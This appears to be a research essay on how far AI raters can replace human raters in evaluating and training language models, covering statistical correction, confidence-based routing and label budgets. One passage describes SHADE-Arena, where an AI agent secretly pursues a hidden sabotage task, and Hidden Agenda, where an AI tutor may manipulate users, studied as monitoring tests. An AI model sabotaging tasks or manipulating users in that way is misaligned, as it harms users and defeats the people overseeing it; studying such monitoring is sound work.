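An AI rater that agrees with people 68% of the time saves at most 13% of the human ratings. One that agrees 85% of the time saves about half, and one that agrees 95% of the time saves 81%. The AI rater in Lee and colleagues' summary experiment agreed with people 78% of the time and would save less than a third, even though its labels trained a model as well as human labels did. The best model at judging research proposals agreed 60% of the time and would save 4%. Even if an AI rater agreed with people 99% of the time, more than 85% of the spending would still go to people.

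When most answers pass, an AI rater's agreement with people is a poor guide to how many human ratings it can save. Suppose that 90% of answers are accurate and an AI rater passes a random 90% of them without reading any. It will agree with people 82% of the time and its average will be exactly right, but its R² is zero, so it doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%.

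One could object that R² understates how good AI raters are, because it compares them with single human votes, which are noisy. The people who rated the Reddit summaries agreed with each other about 75% of the time. If they voted independently and were equally accurate, each picked the better summary about 85% of the time. An AI rater that always picked the better summary would then match a single human vote 85% of the time, for an R² of 0.5, and would appear to save only half of the human ratings.

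I don't think this is a flaw if the aim is to learn how people vote. Even with a perfect judge of summaries, the developer needs votes to find out whether voters split 85 to 15 or 80 to 20. Collecting several votes on each sampled item raises R², but it doesn't help, because a developer with a perfect judge would still need the same total number of votes.

The objection is stronger if the aim is to learn which answers are correct. The correction moves the estimate towards the human average, including any bias that the human raters share. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater was right more often than a majority vote of people, so correcting it with those people's ratings might have made the estimate worse. Kim acknowledges that the method treats human ratings as the gold standard and doesn't deal with unreliable raters. Careful experts could supply the human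 sample instead, but each rating would cost more.

Noisy votes also limit what AI can do for public leaderboards, where visitors choose between two models' answers. Human votes are scarce there. On Arena, a site that ranks models by such votes, the top model in mathematics in October 2026 could have had any true rank from 1 to 29. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the chance of showing people a given pair of models shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate keeps improving at the usual pace, in which four times the data halves the error. The isoquant similarly requires a minimum human input, which is a fixed proportion of the target.

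Sargent and colleagues also tested their version of the correction on 10,000 simulated votes, with AI ratings for another 30,000 prompts. The correction cut the squared error of the models' scores by 36%, about as much as 55% more votes would have. However, a reward model generated the votes, and real voters may be harder to predict.

### The factor-of-two limit

Developers often want to know how good a new model is before any better model exists to judge it. Dorner and colleagues show that the correction has limited value in this situation. If the AI rater's verdicts are right no more often than the new model's answers, R² can't exceed one-half. The correction can then at best double the value of each human rating, so matching the precision of 200 human ratings still takes at least 100.

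To see why, suppose that the new model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and that the AI rater misjudges 100 of the 1,000 answers. In the most helpful case, the rater catches all 100 mistakes but also marks 100 correct answers wrong, so only half of the answers it marks wrong really are wrong, and R² is 0.44. If it instead misses 50 mistakes and marks 50 correct answers wrong, R² is only 0.20.

The theorem assumes yes/no scores, an unbiased estimate and a random human sample. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to AI raters that give probabilities, at least for the tuned correction described above. The theorem also assumes that the AI rater errs at least as often as the model it judges, which is the assumption most open to question. If the rater makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. For example, an AI rater that is wrong 5% of the time, judging a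 model that is wrong 15% of the time, could in principle make each human rating worth up to six human ratings used alone.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two benchmarks by calculating the most that unlimited AI ratings could save. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, GPT-4 was the AI rater, and the saving approached a factor of two for some chatbots but never reached it. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities on MMLU instead of its yes/no verdicts increased the saving, but it stayed below a factor of two for models as strong as Llama 3.1 405B or stronger.

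These models are now old, but using stronger AI raters doesn't by itself remove the limit, because the models they judge have improved too. AI raters can overcome the limit when checking an answer is easier than producing it. On MMLU it isn't, because the rater has to answer the same question with no extra help. A rater that can search the web, run code or consult a reference answer may make far fewer errors than the model it judges. The limit also matters less to a developer who uses a leading model to test a smaller, cheaper one.

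The theorem also applies to human raters. If a developer uses crowdworkers as the cheap raters and experts as the standard, and the crowdworkers are right less often than the model, the crowdworkers' ratings can at best double the value of the experts' ratings.

Developers need human ratings for each new model because an AI rater's bias can differ from model to model, so a bias measured on one model can't simply be reused for the next. Suppose an AI rater marks true-or-false questions using its own answers as the key, and several newer models correctly answer every question the rater does, plus some it gets wrong. Each extra correct answer contradicts the key and counts as an error, so the best model ranks last. When Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4 mark a series of artificially improved versions of Claude Sonnet on MMLU, the ranking was reversed, although GPT-4 was 84% accurate.

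### Collecting the human sample

AI ratings can need correction even when they agree closely with human ratings. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies of two equally good systems and counted how often a standard test on AI ratings found a difference. The rate should have been 5%, but with yes/no ratings it could reach about 37% even at a Cohen's κ (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that an AI rater with some bias but little random error produces small differences that look very certain.

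The bias can also hide a real difference. In another of Arawjo's simulations, a student adds style rules that make an AI tutor's feedback plainer and shorter. The AI rater favours long texts and finds no improvement, scoring the new version 0.08 points lower out of 25, even though its ratings closely match human ones, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. Correcting its ratings with 15 human ratings of each version changes the result to a gain of 1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5.

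Arawjo also estimated how much the correction helps in small studies. With an R² of 0.4, the corrected tests performed as if they had about 1.5 times as many human ratings, and with 0.6, about 2.3 times as many. With 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%, and Arawjo advises dropping any AI rater below that level. But Kim argues that even a modest R² saves human ratings. Both can be right, because the gain depends on the size of the job. On a large job, an R² of 0.2 saves up to a fifth of the human ratings, which is worthwhile when AI ratings cost a cent. With a few dozen human ratings, the developer can't estimate λ precisely, and much of the gain may disappear.

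The correction also depends on how the developer collects the human ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system being compared. The developer should adjust the AI rater's instructions on separate items, because an AI rater tuned on the sample will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere. The sample also has to be random, or the developer has to know each item's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. Leaderboards often break this rule by showing voters the closest contests. When Sargent and colleagues simulated this, the standard correction's 90% confidence intervals almost never contained the true difference for the worst-affected pair of models. When each vote was weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, the intervals for that pair contained the true difference 88% of the time.

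Giving items known but unequal chances of selection can even be an advantage, because AI raters are better at some kinds of item than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI raters (weighted κ) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation. A developer can divide the items into groups, or strata, and have people rate a larger share of the groups that the AI predicts badly. If the groups are equally variable, the best sampling rate in each is proportional to √(1 − R²).

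In Kim's example, the AI rater has an R² of 0.8 on one group of 500 items and 0.3 on another. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the best split uses 33 human ratings in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Kim contrasts this with a split that needs 195, but that split puts most of the human ratings in the group where the AI is more reliable. Sampling both groups at the same rate is a fairer baseline and would take about 102, so the best split needs about 8% fewer. Across the cases Kim examined, the best split reduced the number of human ratings by at most 12.9% compared with equal rates. Stratifying leaves σ at one-half, since the formula keeps the same form with different weights.

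In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested stratified samples on real human preferences from three datasets, using Mistral and Qwen models as AI raters. They sorted the items into ten groups by AI score, sampled the same share of each group and averaged only the human ratings. This cut the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without groups. The correction without groups cut it by about as much, 5% to 38%. Combining the two added little because both use the same information. After sorting, even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 3.5% of the error.

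These figures imply an R² of roughly 0.05 to 0.4, far below the 0.7 in Kim's example. On data like these, matching the precision of 200 human ratings alone would still take about 120 to 190 human ratings combined with the AI ratings. Stronger AI raters might do better, but noise in the human votes would limit the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving more human ratings to the groups where the AI's scores implied more uncertainty. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect ranged from halving the error to raising it by 72%. In the worst case, the AI was almost certain about a group of answers, so this method cut that group's human ratings from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes that developers decide item by item whether a human rating is worth its cost, an approach the next section covers.

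An AI rater with a low overall R² can still be useful for some kinds of question. Suppose its ratings are positively correlated with human ratings on factual questions but negatively correlated on jokes. The two patterns can cancel out, leaving an overall R² of zero, even though its ratings of factual questions are informative. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, prove that applying the correction only where the AI's ratings are informative can give a more precise estimate than applying it everywhere. The developer has to identify those areas from the human sample, which is harder when the sample is small.

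### Correcting the labels that train a model

So far the aim has been to estimate an average, but developers can carry the same correction into training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, DPO calculates a loss, which is larger the more the model favours the answer that the rater rejected. Training lowers the average loss. Xia and colleagues replace that average with:

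corrected loss = (loss with AI labels, all pairs) − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on the pairs that people rated)

The subtracted term estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss, just as the human sample estimated the error in an AI rater's average. If the human-rated pairs came from a different language model, Xia and colleagues reweight them to resemble the pairs in the AI-labelled set. Their second method corrects the estimated rate at which people prefer the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

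To test the corrected loss, they took datasets of human preferences, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI rater, and restored the human labels on a fifth of the pairs. On summaries, a model trained on the mixture as it stood beat the reference summaries 65% of the time. The corrected loss raised this to 79%, close to the 80% for a model trained entirely on human labels. On dialogue, the corresponding figures were 55%, 67% and 68%. (GPT-4o-mini judged the results, and these figures are for nearly deterministic answers.)

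Random flips are an easy case because they add noise without bias. A more realistic test used a small Qwen model as the AI rater and a much larger one in place of people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72% to 79%. Using the larger model's labels for every pair gave 84%, so the correction closed about 60% of the gap. Neither experiment shows how much the AI labels contributed, because the main comparisons don't include a model trained only on the fifth of the data that had human labels. That model might have done nearly as well.

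Whether σ = 1/2 carries over to training is uncertain. Xia and colleagues prove upper limits on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. For the corrected DPO loss, when both sets of pairs come from the same language model, the limit has the form:

c × [1/√M + √(ν/H)]

Here ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and c doesn't depend on the number of labels. If we treat this limit as the actual shortfall, the isoquant is a CES function with r = −1/2, so σ is 2/3. For the second method, the limit depends on the number of labels through 1/H + 1/M, which gives σ = 1/2 again. Both values are below 1, so they imply a minimum number of human labels.

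These values come from an upper limit on the error, which can have a different shape from the error itself. The 2/3 may come from the method of proof, which adds the two sources of error as if they never offset each other. If they are independent, their variances add instead, and σ returns to 1/2. My guess is that σ is between 1/2 and 2/3 for training with this correction, but testing that would require training models with many combinations of human and AI labels. Xia and colleagues kept the human share at 20% in their experiments with flipped labels.

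## Dividing the items between human and AI raters

To estimate an average, a developer has people rate a random sample. But if the developer wants the right verdict on every item, a random sample wastes most of the human ratings on items the AI rater has already judged correctly. It makes more sense to have people rate the items where the AI is likely to be wrong, which researchers call routing.

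In the usual version, the AI rater judges every item and gives each verdict a confidence score. The developer picks a threshold, keeps the AI's verdicts above it, sends the other items to people, and pools the two sets of labels. The change in accuracy, compared with using the AI's verdicts throughout, is:

gain = (share of items sent to people) × (human accuracy on those items − AI accuracy on those items)

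People can therefore be worse raters overall and still raise accuracy if two conditions hold. First, the AI's confidence must track its accuracy, so that the items below the threshold are the ones it tends to get wrong. Second, people's mistakes must differ from the AI's, so that human accuracy falls less than AI accuracy on those items.

### Fact-checking with a confidence threshold

Jain and colleagues got the 1.6-point team gain mentioned in the first section by using routing on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. They measured the AI rater's confidence in a verdict as the share of its samples for that sentence that agreed with the majority of those samples. They recruited 475 people online to rate the same sentences without AI help. Each sentence received 5.5 human ratings on average, and the majority vote counted as the human verdict.

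Over the whole set, the human majority was right about 7 points less often than the AI, and single human raters were right on only 75.1% of sentences. A threshold of 0.62 sent the 280 least confident sentences to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3% of the time, so the gain was:

(280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points

That raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

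Both conditions held here. The AI was 27 points less accurate on the 280 sentences than on the whole set, while people were only 9 points less accurate. If the AI's confidence had been unrelated to its accuracy, the 280 sentences would have resembled the others. People would have been 7 points less accurate than the AI on them, and giving them to people would have lowered overall accuracy by about a point. Overall accuracy would have fallen by the same amount if people had also been 27 points less accurate on the 280 sentences.

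The gain amounts to about 30 more correct labels. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, it took some 1,540 human ratings to get them, or about 50 for each extra correct label. The raters averaged 25 ratings an hour, so each of those labels cost about two hours of work. Single ratings would have been a better buy. In a second round, individual raters working without AI help were right on 69.3% of the same 280 sentences, which is enough for a gain of 1.3 points with less than a fifth of the ratings. (Some of them may have had more practice than the first group.)

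Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured the gain on, so the result probably looks slightly better than it is. In a third round, with more practised raters and the same threshold, accuracy reached 90.3%, which implies that the human majority was now right on about 78% of the 280 sentences. The gain therefore held with different raters, but the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same, so the threshold might still work less well on new material.

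### When more human ratings lower accuracy

Raising the threshold sends more sentences to people, which does harm beyond a certain point. Jain and colleagues found gains only at thresholds below about 0.74, which corresponds to roughly 600 sentences.

| Sentences sent to people | Accuracy of the pooled labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87.7% |
| 280 | 89.3% |
| about 600 | about 87.7% |
| 1,918 | 80.6% |

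The second batch of about 320 sentences cancels the entire gain from the first 280, because the AI was right about 9 percentage points more often than people on that batch. Across all sentences above the 0.62 threshold, the AI was right 92% of the time, compared with 82% for people.

The first and third rows are two points on the same isoquant. They have very different numbers of human ratings but the same number of AI ratings, because the AI rates all 1,918 sentences in every row. The isoquants in the first section all sloped downwards, because an extra human rating always allowed the developer to drop some AI ratings. This one bends back because, past the peak, each extra human rating lowers quality and the developer would need more from the AI to make up for it.

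Economists usually leave out this part of the curve because a firm doesn't have to use a surplus input. A developer can likewise ignore human verdicts on sentences where the AI is confident. The bend comes from the rule that a human verdict always replaces the AI's. A rule that weighed the two verdicts against each other might get some value from the extra ratings.

The amount of human work that routing requires depends heavily on the target accuracy. With this AI rater, any accuracy up to 87.7% requires no human ratings. Reaching 89.3% requires humans to rate 280 sentences, and 90% could not be reached until the raters improved.

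The second rater can also be an AI. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses the same scheme to train language models, but sends the uncertain cases to a slower and more expensive AI judge. A judge that was right on more than 71.3% of the 280 sentences could have replaced the human majority in the first round.

### A smaller gain across several domains

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested routing on 1,586 items from eight datasets, including science questions, long documents, fact-finding and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI systems. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and reported its confidence, and 420 people recruited online answered the same items. The researchers set the routing thresholds on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952.

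The AI was right on 68.9% of those items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of four items, or 0.4 points, over the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The actual rule achieved about a twentieth of that gain. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was wrong on only 12.3% of sentences, so the gain of 1.6 points was at least an eighth of what people could have added.

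The main reason for the difference is that people started much further behind:

| | Fact-checking | Several domains |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human accuracy, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Share of items in the least confident group | 15% | 13% |
| AI accuracy, least confident group | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human accuracy, least confident group | 71.3% | 35.2% |

On the items where the AI was least confident, people gained on it by similar amounts in both experiments, about 18 points in the first and 16.5 in the second. In fact-checking, they had been 7 points behind overall, so the gain put them well ahead. In the experiment covering several domains, they had been 19 points behind and remained slightly worse than the AI on these items.

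The human raters in the second experiment were not specialists, but many of the questions required specialist knowledge. Their majority vote was right on 44% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and on 12.5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Experts would probably have done better but cost more per rating. The raters could also consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have made their mistakes more like the AI's.

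On FACTS Search, a set of questions that people can answer by searching the web, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This is the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking, which the task resembles. On the 20 questions where the AI was least confident, people were right on 45% and the AI on 30%. That is only three more correct answers, but they are three of the four that routing added in the whole experiment.

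The deception tasks had the opposite problem. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out an assigned task and sometimes a hidden, harmful one as well, and the rater decides from a transcript whether the agent's behaviour is suspicious. People and GPT-5-mini disagreed on 60% of these transcripts. People tended to notice familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI noticed sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as a payment of the wrong amount. Their mistakes differed enough that routing each transcript to the better rater could have helped a great deal. But the AI was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so a confidence threshold was no use for picking out the transcripts that people would judge better.

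The kind of item might be a better guide than confidence in such cases. In Hidden Agenda, where an AI tutor may be trying to manipulate a user, people caught social manipulation that the AI missed, and the AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links, that people missed. On FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people answered correctly required looking up a single fact. A developer could have people check for social manipulation and the AI check for suspicious links, although the examples are few and the study did not test such a rule.

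### Confident mistakes

A threshold can work even if the AI is overconfident, because routing depends only on how confidence ranks the items. If an AI rater reports 95% confidence when it is right 80% of the time, the developer can set a higher threshold. Many current models seem to rank items reasonably well. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared models' reported confidence with their accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro (which includes images). More confident answers were generally more accurate, but all eight models tested on MMMU-Pro were overconfident on average, by 10 to 60 points.

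Overconfidence is more harmful if the AI is equally sure of its right and wrong answers. People then never see the confident mistakes and can't detect the problem from the items they do rate. Human ratings of routed items also misrepresent the AI's overall accuracy. A developer who checked only the 280 least confident sentences in the fact-checking experiment would conclude that the AI was right about 60% of the time, when its true accuracy was close to 88%. Developers who use routing therefore still need to check some of the confident items at random.

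Another option is to use agreement between independent models, rather than an AI's stated confidence, to decide which items people should review. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does this when extracting information from historical documents. When the models disagree, people see the conflicting outputs and decide. This catches a mistake that one model makes confidently, but not a mistake that the models share.

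Developers can also choose thresholds that limit the risk of error. Zeng, Huang and colleagues' *HyPAC* (2026) sends easy items to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to people. The developer first obtains human labels for a random sample and uses them to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the error rate for each pair of thresholds. The developer then picks the cheapest pair whose estimate is below a chosen limit. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this cut labelling costs by 78.5% compared with using only human raters, while keeping the error rate below 5%.

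The guarantee assumes that human labels are correct. Under that assumption, sending more items to people can never lower accuracy, and the isoquant can't bend back. The assumption is reasonable if the human raters are experts with an answer key. It would have been a mistake for the raters in the fact-checking experiment, because the procedure would have counted every disagreement as an AI error, including the many cases where the AI was right.

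### Choosing which training labels people provide

Routing may be more valuable for training data than for a finished set of labels, because a reward model can learn from a human correction and apply it to similar cases. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Microsoft and UCLA, is based on this idea.

Xu and colleagues first had GPT-4o label every pair of answers in a dataset, then trained a reward model on those labels and used it to score the same pairs. If the reward model scored GPT-4o's preferred answer far above the other, the label fitted the general pattern and was probably right. If the gap was small or negative, the label was suspect. They automatically reversed the labels with the most negative gaps and had people label the next most suspect pairs. For the next round of training, they included several copies of each human label to give it more weight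 and left out many of the doubtful AI labels. They went through this cycle several times.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about dialogue, GPT-4o's labels matched human labels 74.7% of the time. After people labelled 6% of the pairs, the reward model matched human labels 89.6% of the time. On Reddit summaries, having people label 7% of the pairs raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%.

Random selection did far worse. When Xu and colleagues used the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs and kept GPT-4o's labels for the rest, the improvement per human label was 15.9 times smaller on dialogue and 5.3 times smaller on summaries, a gain of roughly one point on dialogue and two on summaries. Such a small gain is to be expected, because about three-quarters of randomly chosen human labels match GPT-4o's, so human labels for a random 6% of the pairs correct only about 1.5%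 of the dataset.

How the human labels were used in training mattered just as much. In a smaller test on dialogue, the reward model reached 75.7% after five rounds without human labels. With human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful AI labels, it reached 75.8%. The full method, which did both, reached 87.7%.

Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the different sets of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model:

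| Labels used for training | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted mix did better than human labels alone on both tasks. If the two kinds of label were perfect substitutes, a mix of the same total size should fall between the all-AI and all-human results, so this looks like evidence of a curved isoquant, but the comparison was uneven. In the targeted mix, a reward model trained on cleaned data relabelled every pair, while the all-human set kept its noisy labels. Xu and colleagues credit the advantage to this cleaning, which might have improved the human labels too.

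The 6% figure combines two reductions in human labelling. Xu and colleagues ran the method on a quarter of the dataset, which cut the number of human labels fourfold, and targeting cut it about fourfold again, since people labelled only about one pair in four within that quarter. The reward model then labelled the whole dataset. The main comparisons don't include a reward model trained only on a random 6% of human labels, with no AI labels, so it is hard to say how much the AI labels contributed.

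The human labels may also have been unusually consistent. The reward model here matched 88% of the human labels on Reddit summaries, but as the previous section explained, even a perfect judge would match single human votes on such summaries only about 85% of the time. The savings could be smaller with ordinary raters, since some of their corrections would be mistakes.

The idea of choosing pairs for human labelling by their likely benefit is a little older. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) described a method from the research institute Ai2 that uses features of each pair, such as the length of the prompt and the similarity of the two answers. The team collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two. They then fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's score on the RewardBench benchmark from the kinds of pair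 that people had labelled. The formula let them search for a good mixture without training a reward model on each one.

The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and scored higher than using human labels for all of them. The researchers both selected and tested the mixture on RewardBench, so its advantage might be smaller elsewhere. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a person and that very complex ones may be just as hard for people as for an AI. Sending people the hardest items is therefore not always best, as the weak results on Humanity's Last Exam also suggest.

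Developers have since used targeted human labels at a much larger scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) started from 40 million preference pairs, used human-verified labels to guide AI judges, and repeatedly searched for more pairs like those its reward model judged badly. This produced 26 million training pairs.

### Cheap and costly labels under a budget

Routing determines which items people should label, but a developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how many human labels to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, an early experiment at the research group EleutherAI, using hypothetical prices of 10 cents for an unreliable label and a dollar for a correct one. For each budget, they trained Llama 3 8B on various mixtures of the two, with the unreliable labels first, and recorded which mixture gave the most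 accurate model.

The table gives their averages over three question-answering tasks. The last column follows from the prices and the share of cheap labels:

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that are cheap | Share of spending on cheap labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

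With a small budget, the developer should buy only cheap labels, because the same money would buy only a few dozen correct ones, too few to train on. As the number of cheap labels grows, each additional one improves the model less, and correct labels become better value for money. With a large budget, the developer can afford enough correct labels to finish the training, and cheap ones no longer help.

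No single σ can describe this pattern. Under a CES function with fixed prices, the developer buys the two kinds of label in the same proportion at every budget. But the relative price stayed at ten to one while the best ratio of cheap to correct labels fell from nine to one, to less than one to two, to zero as the budget changed. The labels can't be perfect substitutes either, because the developer would then buy only one kind at every budget. An estimate of σ from a single budget could therefore show almost any degree of substitution, depending on the budget chosen.

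Mallen and Belrose also tried using the model's uncertainty to choose which items to label correctly. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget, which is within the margin of error, and made no difference at the larger budgets.

The experiment is only a rough guide to human and AI raters. The cheap labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, and the costly ones were always correct, whereas human raters make mistakes. When Mallen and Belrose used a larger model for the cheap labels, mixtures had less of an advantage because the cheap labels worked better alone. When the model being trained was larger, it needed fewer labels to apply its existing knowledge, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on MMLU questions with only ten correctly labeled examples. For such a model, buying only correct labels may be the best choice even on a tiny budget.

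With actual human raters and a recent AI rater, the costly labels can lose their advantage. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. A human label cost about 8 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent. They measured performance by macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms. For one of their four classifiers, the results were:

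| Training labels | Cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 |

With equal numbers of labels, the other three classifiers did about as well with either source. With the larger set of AI labels, three of the four did better than with the human labels. In this experiment, an AI label was about as useful for training as a human label and cost about an eightieth as much, and the results did not suggest any budget at which a developer should switch to human raters. A likely reason is that each human training label came from a single crowdworker, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other only moderately. The test labels were majority votes of at least three people. Hakimi and colleagues did not train on mixtures of human and AI labels, so a small number of careful human labels might still have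 helped.

They also tested whether it helps to select which comments to label, for example by picking those on which the classifier was least certain. None of the four methods reliably beat random choice, with either human or AI labels. This does not necessarily conflict with the large benefit of targeting in *RLTHF*, because Xu and colleagues searched for labels that an AI had probably got wrong, while Hakimi and colleagues chose comments that had no label yet. An AI filter had also removed the irrelevant comments beforehand, which left less room to improve on random choice.

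Training a classifier on AI labels can make it harder to choose which items people should check later. Classifiers trained on human labels made between 2% and 14% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence. For classifiers trained on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels, the range was 11% to 30%. If a platform used such a classifier to moderate comments and sent only the uncertain cases to people, a larger share of its mistakes would never reach them.

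## AI assistants that help human raters judge

An AI assistant is meant to make each hour of a human rater's work more productive. A good assistant shifts the whole isoquant inwards, so the developer needs fewer human hours to reach the same quality with any given number of AI ratings. The developer may still buy more hours than before, because cheaper oversight can lead it to want more oversight.

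### How yield affects the hours bought

Suppose a rater earns $20 an hour and checks 20 answers an hour. A developer who wants 10,000 checks buys 500 hours. An AI assistant then lets the rater check 40 answers an hour equally well, which cuts the price of a check from $1 to 50 cents, ignoring the small cost of the AI. The developer now needs only 250 hours for 10,000 checks, but if the lower price leads it to order 30,000, it buys 750 hours. At 20,000 checks, it buys the same 500 hours as before and spends the same $10,000.

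More generally, let g be the factor by which the assistant multiplies the yield of an hour. Let ε be the percentage by which the developer's demand for oversight rises when the price of oversight falls by one per cent. Then:

new hours / old hours = g^(ε − 1)

If the assistant doubles the yield, hours fall by 29% at ε = 0.5 and double at ε = 2. Demand probably responds little to price for a fixed test set, where each answer needs one good verdict and a second adds little. Demand may respond strongly for work that developers mostly skip because of the cost, such as reading everything an AI agent did in a day.

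Cheaper human checks can also win work back from AI raters. For small improvements, the standard formula for derived demand implies that human hours rise if:

s × ε + (1 − s) × σ > 1

Here s is the share of spending that goes to people. In the earlier example of correcting an AI rater with a human sample, s was 95% and σ was one-half, so human hours would rise only if ε were above about 1.03. When most of the spending goes to people, the developer's demand for oversight matters far more than σ.

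All this assumes that the assistant raises the yield, which is the number of ratings in an hour times the value of each. If it does, it is probably by making each rating better, because there is little sign that assistants speed people up. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, found that suggested labels from an AI did not make the work faster. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, every form of help made raters slower. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, where people valued the reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed. They also complained that the AI reviews were long, picked at trivia and sometimes misread the papers, all of which takes time to sort out.

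### From search results to verdicts

Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help improve ratings. They used the 280 low-confidence sentences from the routing experiment. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, less often than the raters it was helping.

The raters worked in ten separate groups, with 72 people in each on average. One group had no help beyond ordinary web searches. The others saw different parts of the AI's fact-check, which could include its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict and its confidence. One group saw two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. These are the results for five of the groups:

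| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | – | – | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | – | – | 64.9% |

(The figure of 45% follows from the others in its row. Jain and colleagues give the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another, and the lower figure fits the breakdown.)

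Showing raters quoted evidence alone was the only form of help that clearly beat no help. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they gained about 15 points on the sentences it had judged correctly but lost about as much on those it had got wrong, because they relied on it too much. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor offering to double raters' pay if they reached 80% accuracy eliminated this over-reliance. Evidence alone gave raters about half of the gain with no loss. One likely reason is that the AI can quote useful evidence even when its verdict is wrong, and raters who see only the quotations can draw a better conclusion from them.

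If the accuracies in the table held for other items, showing raters the verdict would be the best choice only in a narrow range, even on items where the AI is more reliable. Raters who saw the verdict would do better than raters who saw only evidence once the AI was right on more than 74% of items, but above 76%, the AI alone would do better than either group. Jain and colleagues found much the same when they varied the help according to the AI's confidence, since no mixture beat a single form of help.

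Evidence may still not make an hour of rating much more informative. If raters' mistakes are random and independent, raising accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% makes each rating worth about 1.5 unassisted ones, or about 1.8 if accuracy started at 67.3%. But evidence was one of the forms of help that slowed raters down considerably. If a rating with evidence takes twice as long, the developer would do better to buy more unassisted ratings.

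### Raters who share an assistant

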